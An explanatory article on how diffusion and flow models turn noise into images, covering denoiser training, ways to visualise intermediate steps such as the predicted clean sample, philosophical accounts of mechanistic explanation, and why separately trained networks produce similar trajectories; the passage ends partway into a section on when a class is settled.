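# Watching diffusion and flow models generate, and explaining how they do it

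## How diffusion and flow models generate, and what would explain them

Diffusion models and flow models are two closely related kinds of generative model, which learn from a large collection of images, videos, sounds or texts and then produce new ones. Both start from random noise and turn it into a finished sample, usually over tens of small steps. Many image and video generators work this way, and Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma (2026) applies the idea to text.

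Each step produces a partly denoised state, which software can turn into a picture. Played in order, the pictures seem to show the model working out the image, as shapes emerge from the noise, then edges, then surfaces. How fully they show this depends on what the model computes at each step, which is mostly not visible in the pictures, and on what we accept as an explanation. Philosophers of science have debated explanation for decades, largely with cells and brains in mind, and much of what they concluded also applies to neural networks.

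### Learning to remove noise

Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, suggests asking two things of any unfamiliar generative system: what has it learned, and what operations turn that into a sample? A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a noisy image. The network that does this is the denoiser. To train it, a program takes an image x0 from the collection, draws an array ε of Gaussian random numbers of the same size, picks a noise level t, and mixes the two:

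x_t = √ᾱ_t · x0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The quantity ᾱ_t follows a fixed schedule, from about 1 at t = 0 (a clean image) to about 0 at t = 1 (pure noise). When ᾱ_t is 0.25, for example, the image is multiplied by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87 before they are added. The denoiser receives x_t and t and outputs ε_θ(x_t, t), an estimate of the noise ε, where θ stands for the network's weights. Training adjusts these weights to reduce the average squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². Because the program generated the noise, the correct answer is available without human labeling.

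Substituting the predicted noise into the mixing equation and solving for x0 gives an estimate of the finished image, called the predicted clean sample x̂0. Up to a scaling factor, the predicted noise is also an estimate of the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would raise its probability fastest. This is why much the same network is called "denoising" in some papers and "score-based" in others.

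Generation starts at t = 1 with pure noise. A short program called the sampler runs the denoiser network on this noise, uses the output to compute a slightly less noisy state, and repeats the process on each new state until t = 0. The sequence of states is the trajectory. Training never runs this loop. Each training example is one image at one noise level, so the objective doesn't score whole trajectories or specify that a rough sketch should form before the detail. If trajectories do follow that order, something other than an explicit training target must explain it.

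Flow matching is a newer recipe. It replaces the noise schedule with a straight line between image and noise:

x_t = (1 − t)x0 + tε

Differentiating with respect to t gives the velocity of a point that travels along the line, ε − x0. The network v_θ(x_t, t) learns to predict this velocity, again by squared error. (Many papers on flow models number time the other way, with noise at 0, which flips the sign.)

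However, many such lines pass through the same point. The network receives only x_t and t, which do not reveal which image and noise were mixed, so squared-error training teaches it to predict the average velocity over all the pairs that could have produced the point. Suppose the training data consist of two equally common one-pixel images, with values −1 and +1, and the network receives the state 0.4 at t = 0.5. Either the image was +1 and the noise −0.2, or the image was −1 and the noise 1.8. The smaller noise value is more likely, so the odds are about 83 to 17 in favour of +1. The two velocities are −1.2 and 2.8, and their weighted average is about −0.53, which matches neither pair. Generation follows this velocity backwards, from noise towards data, so the negative value moves the state upwards. As the state rises, the odds shift further towards +1, and a trajectory with enough steps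 ends there.

What the network learns is thus a velocity field, an arrow for every position at every time. To generate, the sampler follows the arrows in small steps:

x_{t−Δt} = x_t − Δt · v_θ(x_t, t)

*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) treats diffusion as one way of building the path between noise and data within flow matching. Methods for studying one kind of model therefore tend to transfer to the other.

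The two also offer the same choice between deterministic and random samplers. A deterministic sampler adds no noise after the start, so the initial noise and the prompt determine the whole trajectory. A random sampler, like the one in the original diffusion papers, adds a small amount of fresh noise at each step, so two runs from the same starting point drift apart. Chen explains that diffusion models permit either kind. A researcher who alters something inside the network at one step and compares the outcome with an unaltered run needs the two runs to be otherwise identical. With a random sampler, that means using the same noise draws in both runs.

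### From prompt to picture

The first versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly published image generator from 2022, process a prompt such as "a red bicycle against a stone wall" with a prompt encoder, a language network that other researchers had already trained. The encoder splits the text into words and word pieces, pads the list to 77 entries and turns each entry into a vector of 768 numbers. It runs once, and its output stays the same for the rest of the generation process.

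The sampler then draws the initial noise, a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers in all. The finished picture will have 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, or 786,432 numbers. The noise is smaller because the model works in a latent space, a compressed code for images. A separate pair of networks defines the code: an encoder, which compressed the training images, and a decoder, which turns codes back into pixels. Chen describes such a system as combining two ways of generating, an iterative one for the code and a direct one for the final picture. Because the states of the trajectory are codes rather than pictures, anyone who wants to display one has to choose a method of translating it.

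At each step of the loop, the denoiser receives the current state, the time t and the text vectors. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the 64 × 64 grid in stages to 8 × 8, so that each position summarises a large region, and then expands the grid back. Shortcut connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. Many later models instead use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent grid into patches and passes them, like the words of a sentence, through a stack of similar blocks in which every patch can use information from every other.

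The prompt enters through cross-attention. In a cross-attention layer, each image position computes a query vector, and each entry of the prompt supplies a key vector and a value vector. The match between the query and an entry's key determines that entry's weight. The weights add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. One position may put most of its weight on "bicycle" and another on "wall". Each word has a weight at every position, so its weights form a small map, which makes them popular for display. Some newer transformers drop the separate cross-attention layer and let the text and image vectors attend to one another in a single sequence.

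Most systems add guidance, a way of making the image follow the prompt more closely. The sampler calls the denoiser twice at each step, with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_empty + w · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

At w = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. A common setting is around 7.5, which pushes the state well beyond either call's prediction. The trajectory therefore depends partly on a line of arithmetic outside the network.

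A run of 50 steps with guidance makes 100 denoiser calls. The decoder then runs once to produce the picture of the bicycle. The number of steps can vary. Chen cites consistency models and a method called MeanFlow, which can generate in a single step. A single-step run has no intermediate states to display, although the network does as much computation in that step as any other network of its size.

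### Two places to look

An observer can look at the state between steps or at the activations within a step. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the denoiser computes on the way from the state to the prediction. The trajectory contains only the results of this computation. In the early Stable Diffusion U-Net, the first layer alone produces 320 numbers at each of the 4,096 grid positions, about 1.3 million in total, or eighty times as many as the state contains, and dozens of layers follow.

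An ordinary image model discards its activations at the end of each step. The next step starts again from the state, the time and the text vectors, so anything one step passes to later ones must be in the state. The trajectory is therefore a complete record of what passes between steps (some samplers also reuse earlier predictions, but those too are outputs). The record may still be hard to read, because a faint pattern that looks like leftover noise to a viewer could in principle carry information that the next step depends on. Some models also pass on more than a displayable state. DiffusionGemma, for example, passes a set of vectors from step to step alongside its current draft of the text.

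*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A model has *variable transparency* if people can understand snapshots of its intermediate state, and *algorithmic transparency* if those snapshots are enough to reconstruct how it reached its output. Similarly, a chess spectator may understand every position without knowing why a player chose a move. This reconstruction is harder for diffusion models than for ordinary language models, which write one word after another and never revise earlier words. In a diffusion model, every part of the state can change at every step and influence every other part, so the order in which parts appear need not match the order in which they determined one another.

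The same paper borrows a measure called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no state people can interpret. If the states between steps are interpretable, the chain is about one pass through the network. If they are not, the chain is the whole run, about T times as long for T steps. The measure therefore depends heavily on whether people can interpret the states they can display. For DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues tested this by cutting the vectors down to a few candidate words per position and checking that the model still performed, rather than by inspecting the states.

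### What counts as an explanation

We can judge these displays by whether they give a mechanistic explanation. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. A mechanistic explanation therefore names the parts, says what each does, and shows how their arrangement produces the phenomenon. In a denoiser, the candidate parts are layers, single attention units, or directions in activation space, and the phenomenon might be that the bicycle comes out red.

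A description can be accurate and predict well without explaining anything. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives the example of Ptolemy's epicycles, which predict where the planets will appear in the night sky but do not explain why the planets move. Craver's main example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The equations reproduced the pulse's shape, speed and threshold, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had only described how the membrane's permeability changes over time, and that equations of a very different form might have fitted equally well. The explanation came later, with the discovery of protein channels that open and close. Similarly, a formula that correctly predicts a diffusion trajectory may only describe it, as long as different internal workings could have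 produced the same trajectory.

A sampler's trajectory is more than a sequence in time, because each state helps to cause the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists temporal sequences among the things that are not mechanisms, because Tuesday does not cause Wednesday. The entry also distinguishes etiological explanations, which trace a result back to its causes, from constitutive explanations, which reveal the inner workings of a system. A trajectory provides an etiological explanation. For example, the bicycle is on the left because there was already a dark mass on the left at t = 0.7. How the denoiser turned that mass into a bicycle is a constitutive question. In the entry's terms, a model that shows only how the states of a whole system evolve contains relevant information about the mechanism but is not a mechanistic model.

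The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a long dispute over how much detail an explanation needs, in which critics of Craver argue that leaving detail out can improve one. Some regularities may follow from general constraints that any arrangement of parts would obey. If many different networks produce nearly the same trajectory because the training data and the objective constrain them to, then an account of the data and the objective explains the trajectory, and a list of layers adds little. That account still wouldn't explain how a given network meets the constraint, or what would break if a layer failed. The question determines which kind of account is needed, and the two are easy to confuse when both are called "understanding the model".

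Craver also warns that words such as "encode", "represent" and "process" are often fillers for an activity that nobody has yet identified. This applies almost directly to interpretability research. The words are harmless as placeholders, but "layer 12 encodes depth" can sound like a finding about a mechanism when all anyone has shown is that depth can be predicted from layer 12.

Showing that one thing causes another, rather than just predicting it, takes an intervention. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, X causes Y if some suitable manipulation of X would change Y. A barometer's reading, for example, predicts a storm because air pressure drives both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The difficult part is defining a suitable manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out Woodward's four conditions. The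 intervention alone must fix the value of X; it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X; it must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route; and it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain direction in one layer's activations makes the bicycle red. Changing the prompt to "a blue bicycle" will change both that activation and the colour, but this doesn't show that the direction caused the colour change, because the new word also reaches every other cross-attention layer. Overwriting the activation directly, while holding the prompt, the initial noise and everything upstream fixed, comes much closer to what Woodward requires. *Causation and Manipulability* describes an ideal that experimenters in medicine or economics can rarely meet. In a neural network, researchers can inspect and replace every number, one part at a time,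 which is why *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) finds this style of explanation well suited to such systems.

Interventions also let us grade explanations. A better explanation lets us answer more of what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions, such as what would happen if the activation were twice as large, the prompt longer, or the layer absent. A relation may hold only over a limited range, as Hooke's law holds for a spring until it is stretched too far. Similarly, an edit that recolours the bicycle at moderate strength but wrecks the picture at high strength may still have identified a cause.

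An explanation of how a model generates also depends on what counts as part of the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define their field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic (about real entities inside the model), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines "model-level" as focusing on the neural network rather than the sampling method. Taken strictly, that rules out most of what a trajectory shows. The restriction matters little for a question about a chatbot's next word, but it matters more for a diffusion model, because guidance, step size and added noise all shape the image and are outside the network. Engels and colleagues include the entire computation of a run, with its sampling loop. Their boundary is better for explaining why a particular image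 came out, while the narrower one is right for explaining how the denoiser makes a prediction.

### Four claims behind one word

A paper that calls a generative model's intermediate states interpretable may be making any of four claims, which need very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that people can inspect a state. For example, they can decode the latent at t = 0.6 and recognise a bicycle. Showing the decoded picture is enough evidence for this claim, but the claim does not establish whether the denoiser responds to the features the viewer noticed.

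A stronger claim is that someone can decode a property from a state or an activation. At t = 0.9, for example, the display shows little but static, yet a probe (a small trained model) predicts from the activations which parts of the finished scene will be near and which far. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on images it was not trained on, compared with the accuracy of a similar probe that uses only the noisy state or the activations of an untrained network. A good score establishes that the information is present, but the information may be a by-product of whatever produces the image.

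The claim that the model *uses* the property is causal, so the evidence has to come from an intervention. If a researcher shifts the activation along the direction that the probe found, and the wall in the finished picture moves back while the bicycle and the light stay the same, the direction plays a part in producing depth. A random shift of the same size should not have this effect. Even then, the result does not show how earlier layers worked out the depth or what later layers do with it.

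The strongest claim is that researchers can give a full mechanistic explanation, which means reconstructing the whole computation: which components derive the layout from the noise and the prompt, which components use it, how their roles change between t = 1 and t = 0, and what would happen if any of this were different. Mechanistic explanations range from what Craver calls a mechanism sketch, which has gaps and acknowledged placeholders, to an ideally complete description too unwieldy for anyone to use. A researcher can fully explain a small behaviour, such as how the model places one object relative to another, without having an account of the model as a whole.

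The four rise in strength, but they need not be achieved in order. A probe can decode a property from activations that show no visible pattern. If deleting a component badly degrades the images, that is evidence that the model uses it, even when researchers don't know what property it carries. Engels and colleagues' terms correspond loosely to the same four. Variable transparency includes inspecting and decoding, and also requires that the readable part be the part that matters. Algorithmic transparency is close to reconstruction at the level of steps, and could in principle be achieved without knowing anything about the layers inside the denoiser.

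## What pictures of the intermediate steps show

The same run can look very different depending on the formula used to turn its steps into pictures. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, tracked one Stable Diffusion run for the prompt "a portrait of an aristocrat". When they decoded the noisy states, an almost complete portrait seemed to come out of the static. When they displayed the denoiser's estimate of the finished image instead, a rough outline was there from the first step, and a blob above the face later became a hat.

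### The noisy state

The most common way to show the intermediate steps is to pass each state of the trajectory through the decoder. The early frames look mostly like noise because the states are mostly noise and the decoder learned to translate only clean codes. On a flow model's straight path, for example, the state at t = 0.8 is one-fifth image and four-fifths noise. *Probing Latent Diffusion* (Lemke and KC, 2022), a student project on early versions of Stable Diffusion, examined runs of 100 steps. Roughly the first 20 frames looked like pure noise, and the subject of the prompt became visible only 40–50% of the way through.

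Even the later frames are less informative than they look. Wang and Vastola found that a cross-fade between the starting noise and the finished image, weighted by the noise schedule, accounts for 97.5% of the variance in Stable Diffusion's trajectories. You could therefore reproduce most of the sequence from its first and last frames without running the denoiser again.

Subtracting each state from the next shows what a step added. Wang and Vastola found that these differences often look like a sketch of the final picture early on and become noisy towards the end. The noise schedule explains much of this. Under the usual diffusion schedule, the weight of the image rises quickly at first while the weight of the noise barely falls. Near the end, the weight of the noise falls quickly while the weight of the image barely rises. On a flow model's straight path, both weights change at a constant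 rate, so every difference contains equal amounts of image and noise.

Lemke and KC also mapped the difference between the two denoiser calls that guidance requires, one with the prompt and one without. The map shows where in the picture the prompt changes the predicted noise. For "small marble statue of the eiffel tower on a desk", the tower's outline was visible after the first step, while the decoded state was still unreadable at step 15. The map has no colour, and it locates the prompt's effect without showing how the network produced it. (Attention heat maps look similar, but they display weights inside the network.)

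### The predicted clean sample

A more informative display uses the denoiser's output to estimate the finished sample. In a flow model, the mixing equation is equivalent to x_t = x0 + t(ε − x0), which is the clean sample plus t times the velocity. Subtracting the predicted velocity gives the estimate:

x̂0 = x_t − t · v_θ(x_t, t)

*Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) gives the general conversions between predictions of noise, velocity and clean sample, so the same picture can be made whichever one a network outputs. Making it takes almost no extra computation, because the sampler has already run the denoiser. Karras, Aittala and colleagues point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) that, with their recommended noise schedule, a single sampler step from the current state to t = 0 lands exactly on this estimate. The same is true on a flow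 model's straight path. The picture therefore shows where the run would end if the current velocity never changed.

This kind of display dates from the start of modern diffusion models. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) came to it by treating the model as a way to compress data, in which a receiver who gets the states one at a time can estimate the full image at any point. They computed this estimate, x̂0, throughout 1,000-step runs of a model that generates tiny photographs, and printed the results as strips of pictures. Large features appeared first and details last, and many later displays show the same order.

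In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) turned the same formula into a debugging tool called DT-Visualization (DT stands for "diffusion target"). They say it shows what the model "thinks" the final image will be. Given how the denoiser was trained, the formula supports a more modest description.

### Why the prediction is an average

Just as a flow model's velocity is an average over all the pairs of image and noise that could have produced a state, x̂0 is an average over the clean samples in those pairs. Let m be the average of the compatible clean samples, each weighted by its probability given x_t. For any answer z, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

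E‖z − x0‖² = ‖z − m‖² + E‖x0 − m‖²

(The cross term is zero because the deviations of x0 from its average cancel out.) The second part does not depend on z, so the best answer is z = m.

The result also holds for a network that predicts velocity. Every compatible pair of x0 and ε produces the same x_t, so averaging x_t = x0 + t(ε − x0) over these pairs gives x_t = m + t · v, where v is the average velocity. The display's formula, x_t − t · v, therefore equals m. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) proves that the optimal output is a conditional average of this kind for each common training target, including noise, score and velocity. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same average from Tweedie's formula, a result in statistics that finds it by moving the noisy state a set distance along the score. On a flow model's path,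 the formula is m = (x_t + t² · score)/(1 − t).

An ideally trained denoiser's x̂0 is thus a blend of all the finished samples consistent with the noisy state. Karras and colleagues computed this ideal x̂0 directly for a collection of small photographs and found that it approaches the average of the whole collection as the noise increases. A vague face in the first frame from a face generator may therefore be little more than the average training face.

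Pictures from real systems differ from this ideal. A trained network only approximates the average. In a latent model, the average is over codes, and decoding an average code does not generally produce the average of the decoded pictures. Guidance also pushes the prediction beyond the average for the prompt, so a picture computed from the guided prediction can exaggerate features that the prompt makes more likely.

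### An object on the left or on the right

The one-pixel training set from the flow-matching example can also stand for an object that is equally often on the left (−1) and on the right (+1). At time t, samples from the right produce states centred on 1 − t, and samples from the left produce states centred on −(1 − t). In both cases the noise has standard deviation t. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves at x_t gives odds of exp(2(1 − t)x_t/t²) to 1 in favour of the right. The average is the probability of right minus the probability of left, which simplifies to

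x̂0 = tanh((1 − t)x_t / t²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The first three columns of the table hold the state at 0.5 and change only the time. The last two follow an actual deterministic run that starts from 0.5 at t = 1.

| t | x̂0, state held at 0.5 | Probability of right | State in an actual run | x̂0 in that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.155 | 58% | 0.41 | 0.13 |
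| 0.5 | 0.76 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | nearly 100% | 0.74 | 1.00 |

To get pictures, replace −1 and +1 with two whole images that differ only in where the object is. The denoiser averages pixel values, not positions, so an x̂0 of 0.155 does not place the object slightly right of centre. It produces a double exposure, with a ghost of the object at 42% strength on the left and another at 58% on the right. At t = 0.5 the left ghost is down to 12%, and by t = 0.2 it has gone. (The numbers carry over exactly if the two images are as far apart as −1 and +1. Real images differ in many more pixels, which together provide more evidence, so the change comes earlier in the run.)

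The same formula produces every frame in this sequence and does not search or choose, though a viewer could easily describe the sequence as a model considering two positions and then choosing one. The left ghost fades because a reading of 0.5 is stronger evidence for the right when there is less noise. A real denoiser might do something more elaborate, but if its output is close to the average, the pictures will look the same either way. Overlapping solutions in half-finished video frames raise the same problem.

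The ghosts can appear even when the outcome is already fixed. In this example, a deterministic run that starts above zero always ends on the right, because the velocity at zero is zero and no trajectory can cross that point. The starting noise therefore determines the outcome before the first step. At t = 0.8, the picture still shows the two positions at 56% and 44%. Those percentages describe how often such a state comes from each position in the training process, not where this particular run will end.

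Karras and colleagues sketched trajectories for the same two-point data. Under their preferred schedule, the paths are nearly straight at high noise, where they point towards the average of the data, and nearly straight again at low noise, where they point towards one of the two values. They bend only in a short stretch in between. With real photographs, too, the ideal prediction changes mostly within a fairly narrow range of noise levels. Averaging alone should therefore produce a sudden "decision" in a film of x̂0.

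This matters for the best-known example from DT-Visualization, in which Gandikota and Bau gave SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, the prompt "Image of dog and cat sitting on sofa". The finished picture contained only a dog, but at an intermediate step x̂0 showed what looked like a cat's face. They concluded that the model had started to generate a cat and then dropped it, and that diffusion models can "change their mind". Lemke and KC had concluded the opposite from their prompt maps for three other prompts, in which the early outlines stayed in place.

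The pictures don't establish either conclusion. An average contains a faint cat's face whenever a fair share of the compatible images have a cat there, and the face fades if later states make those images less likely. This can happen without anything in the network deciding on a cat or reversing that decision. One component of the network may have represented a cat and another may have suppressed it, but researchers would have to look at the activations to find out.

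### Finishing the run from an intermediate state

Another way to display a state is to run the sampler from it to the end. This replaces the blurred average with a finished picture, and a random sampler can produce many different pictures from the same state. Ho, Jain and Abbeel froze a state partway through generating a face and completed it several times with fresh noise. The completions shared everything but fine detail when the state was frozen late, and only large-scale features when it was frozen early.

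The spread of such completions shows the different outcomes that a single x̂0 averages together. In the two-position example, an accurate random sampler that starts from 0.5 at t = 0.8 would end on the right in about 58 out of 100 runs. The same method could help explain the missing cat. If many completions of the intermediate state contained a cat, that state had not determined whether the final image would contain one, and the later noise did. If none did, the face in x̂0 was an artefact of guidance or an error in the prediction.

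Lemke and KC used a quicker version. They took each state from a 33-step run for "Rhino in a street" and finished it in five steps without the prompt, so any rhino had to come from what was already in the state. The first state produced an abstract blur, the fourth something like an animal, and the ninth a rhino. Over ten runs with various prompts, a main object from the prompt became recognisable after 12.3 steps on average, or 37% of the run. This was only a little earlier than in the ordinary display, and they judged what counted as recognisable themselves.

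The test had to leave out the prompt. When Lemke and KC finished the same states with the prompt, a rhino appeared from the first state onward, because the five finishing steps supplied it. The shortcut also made late states worse. It fed each state into a new run as if it were the starting noise, so the denoiser received nearly clean images labelled as very noisy ones. Restarting from each state's own noise level would avoid this.

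### Changing one step

The displays so far leave the original run unchanged, at least up to the chosen state. In *Interpretable Concept Evolution Flow in Diffusion Models*, Liu, Wang and Cui (2026) instead disturb one step, let the run continue normally and show the finished image. They repeat this for every step and line up the results. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a prompt for a photo of apple pie, the decoded states of an ordinary run are mostly noise, whereas each of their pictures is clear.

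Their disturbance acts on guidance. At the chosen step, they set the noise prediction for the empty prompt to zero. The guidance formula, with its terms rearranged, is

ε̂ = w · ε_prompt − (w − 1) · ε_empty

so the change leaves only w · ε_prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that this exposes generic structure which guidance normally suppresses. To measure the results, they use one vision model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase and another that finds named objects. They report a consistent progression from coarse to fine, along with concepts that show up when they disturb certain steps and are absent from the ordinary display.

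This is an intervention, so unlike a film of x̂0, it supports a causal claim about how changing a step in this way changes the finished image. But each picture in the row is the end of a different altered run, and a concept that appears in only one of them may be a product of the alteration. The alteration is also large. The two noise predictions are often similar, so dropping the empty-prompt prediction at w = 7.5 makes the step remove about 7.5 times as much predicted noise as usual. A random change of the same size at the same step would show how much of the effect comes from the missing prediction and how much from the size of the change.

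Gandikota and Bau combined a display with a gentler intervention to study distilled models, which are trained further to finish in a few steps and tend to produce similar pictures from different starting noise. The decoded states of the distilled and original models looked much alike. But in x̂0, the distilled model's layout was in place after one step, while the original model needed about 30% of its steps to get equally close to its final image. This suggested that the distilled model's first step was limiting the variety of its pictures.

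The comparison alone could not establish that, because the two models' predictions mean different things. The original model learned to predict an average, which is blurred at high noise. The distilled model was trained to produce a finished-looking picture almost at once, so we would expect its first prediction to be sharp. Gandikota and Bau therefore tested the idea by running the original model for the first of four steps and the distilled model for the other three. They measured variety as the average visual distance between pictures for the same prompt, using five prompts with 100 pictures each. The distance rose from 0.264 for the distilled model to 0.350 for the combination, slightly above the original model's 0.337. Skipping the distilled model's first step also increased variety but reduced quality somewhat.

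### Spotting failures, timing edits and teaching

The most practical use of these displays is to catch a bad run early. If x̂0 shows no trace of a requested object a third of the way through, a user can restart with new noise and save the remaining two-thirds of the computation. This check can miss failures, because an object that is visible early can still disappear, as the cat did. Lemke and KC looked for an automatic warning sign in the size of the prompt's effect at each step. A pattern that seemed to separate good from bad pictures of "pyramids in Kansas" mostly failed to hold across 130 images for several prompts. The average curves for good and bad pictures differed, but individual runs varied too much for the difference to be useful.

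Displays can also suggest when to edit. If the layout in x̂0 has stopped changing while textures are still forming, a new prompt is more likely to alter an object's surface than its position. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) offers a way to test such guesses directly, in both diffusion and flow models, by switching the prompt at a chosen step, finishing the run and checking whether the new concept appears. Repeating this at different steps shows how late an edit can still succeed, which can't be determined from a single picture.

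The best-documented teaching tool is Diffusion Explainer, a website where visitors can step through Stable Diffusion runs. It shows a decoded picture of the state at every step and lets visitors change the guidance strength and the starting noise. It also compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, and plots each run as a path on a flat map. In *Diffusion Explainer* (2023), Lee, Hoover and colleagues tested the website on 56 people who knew little about AI. Each participant used the website and read a popular blog post about Stable Diffusion, in varying order, then rated both out of five.

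Of the 56 participants, 44 preferred the website. They rated it well above the blog post for explaining guidance strength (4.29 against 2.91) and the effect of changing the prompt (4.16 against 2.86). However, the control for moving between steps (3.98) and the map of paths (3.96), which display the trajectory most directly, scored lowest of the eight features that participants rated. Those scores are still good, but nothing in the study suggests that watching the steps helped most.

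The ratings also measure how much people felt they had learned. The only quiz questions were simple checks that participants had used the tools, such as asking which guidance values the website offers, and Lee and colleagues excluded anyone who failed them. Neither the ratings nor the checks show whether the displays help people predict what a model will do. To test that, researchers could show people x̂0 from the first third of a run and ask which requested objects will be in the finished picture, or what changing the prompt at that step would do. They could then compare the answers with those of people who saw only the prompt.

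## Why different networks can share one trajectory

Every picture of a run is made from the denoiser's outputs, and training pushes all denoisers towards the same outputs if they share a collection of images and a noise schedule. Only one function then has the lowest error, and it returns m, the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy state x_t. On a flow model's path, the best velocity is v = (x_t − m)/t, and a deterministic sampler uses nothing else from the network. Two networks that output the same velocities therefore take the same starting noise through the same states to the same image, even if their layers compute those velocities differently.

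In the earlier example, an object is equally often on the left (−1) and on the right (+1), and the best prediction follows a tanh curve. One program could store both images, calculate how probable each is given the state, and average them accordingly. Another could evaluate the tanh curve without storing any images, and a third could look up the answer in a large table. All three produce the same film, but they break in different ways. For example, only the first can fail because its stored right-hand image is damaged. Watching more runs or using a better display would not help an observer tell the programs apart, because their outputs are the same. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several mechanisms equally well.

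Real networks only approximate the ideal function, so their trajectories differ somewhat. Near a boundary between outcomes, a small difference can change the result. In the example, states of 0.01 and −0.01 lead to opposite sides.

### The same noise in different networks

In practice, separately trained models produce surprisingly similar pictures from the same starting noise. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The models included U-Nets and a transformer, and differed in training procedure and noise schedule. Each pair of models generated pictures from the same 10,000 starting noises with deterministic samplers, and a copy-detection network scored how similar the two pictures from each noise were. Even for the least similar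 pair of models, 70% of the picture pairs scored above 0.6, where 1 means identical. GANs and VAEs, two older kinds of generator that turn noise into a picture in one pass, showed no such agreement.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, explain the contrast between GANs and diffusion models. Rotating a GAN's noise space changes which noise produces which picture but not the overall distribution of pictures, so training does not favor one assignment over another. In a diffusion model, the data determine the score at every noisy state, and the score determines where each starting noise ends up.

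The models don't even need to share training images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained two U-Nets on non-overlapping sets of about 100,000 faces each. From the same noise, the networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either set. When trained on 100 images or fewer, each network reproduced its own training images.

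Near the end of a run, the average over a finite training set contains only the nearest training image, so the ideal denoiser for that set would copy it. If the two face generators had come close to this ideal, they would have produced different people. Instead, they shared something closer to the ideal denoiser for faces in general.

Much of the agreement comes from simple properties of the data. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 small face photographs. All four models generated similar faces from the same noise, and so did a linear formula that uses only the average image and the covariance (how strongly each pair of pixels varies together). When they split the data into halves with different averages or different amounts of variation, models trained on those halves agreed much less. However, the deep networks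 disagreed with one another far more than the linear theory predicts, so these statistics are only part of the explanation.

These studies compared finished pictures rather than trajectories. But a cross-fade between the starting noise and the finished picture accounts for nearly all the variance in an ordinary trajectory, so runs that share the same noise and finished picture also pass through similar states. This doesn't establish that the networks work differently inside, since a U-Net and a transformer might have similar internal representations. Researchers would have to examine the activations to find out.

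### Why outlines come before details

Photographs vary more in their large-scale patterns, such as which areas are light or dark, than in their fine texture. Wang and Vastola based a theory of trajectories on this fact. They replaced the image collection with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that has the same average and covariance, and solved the deterministic sampler's equation exactly.

In this simplified world, every image is the average image plus independent amounts of certain fixed patterns, called principal components. Let s be the standard deviation of one pattern's amount across the collection, and let c be the amount of that pattern in the starting noise. For a flow model's straight path, the amount of the pattern in x̂0 at time t works out as

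s · c · (1 − t)s / √((1 − t)²s² + t²)

The first part, s · c, is the amount in the finished picture. The rest is a fraction that rises from 0 to 1 over the run, and it rises sooner for patterns that vary more:

| Standard deviation of the pattern | t = 0.8 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 24% | 71% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 10% | 37% |

A pattern emerges in x̂0 around when the noise has fallen to the level of the pattern's variation. This calculation uses no property of the network. The outline appears first because layout varies more than texture, and the order would reverse in a dataset where texture varied more than layout.

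Wang and Vastola tested the theory on existing models of handwritten digits, small photographs and celebrity faces. A linear formula based only on the average and covariance of the training images predicted the early part of each trajectory and the layout of the finished picture well. It was less accurate for edges and other details, and for the small photographs the real trajectory began to diverge clearly from the prediction after about 20 steps. For the digits and small photographs, they could use the formula in place of the first 40% of steps with little visible change, but replacing more than 20% visibly distorted the larger pictures of faces. What a network computes beyond the formula therefore matters mainly in the later steps.

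### When a class is settled

A single Gaussian cannot describe discrete properties, such as whether an animal is a cat or a dog. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) compared the emergence of such properties to a phase transition, like water freezing. At high noise, all states lie in one basin and move towards the same average. As the noise falls, the basin splits into several, each leading to a different class. Biroli and colleagues, Sclocchi and colleagues, and Li and Chen have studied the short period when this split happens, often called the critical window.

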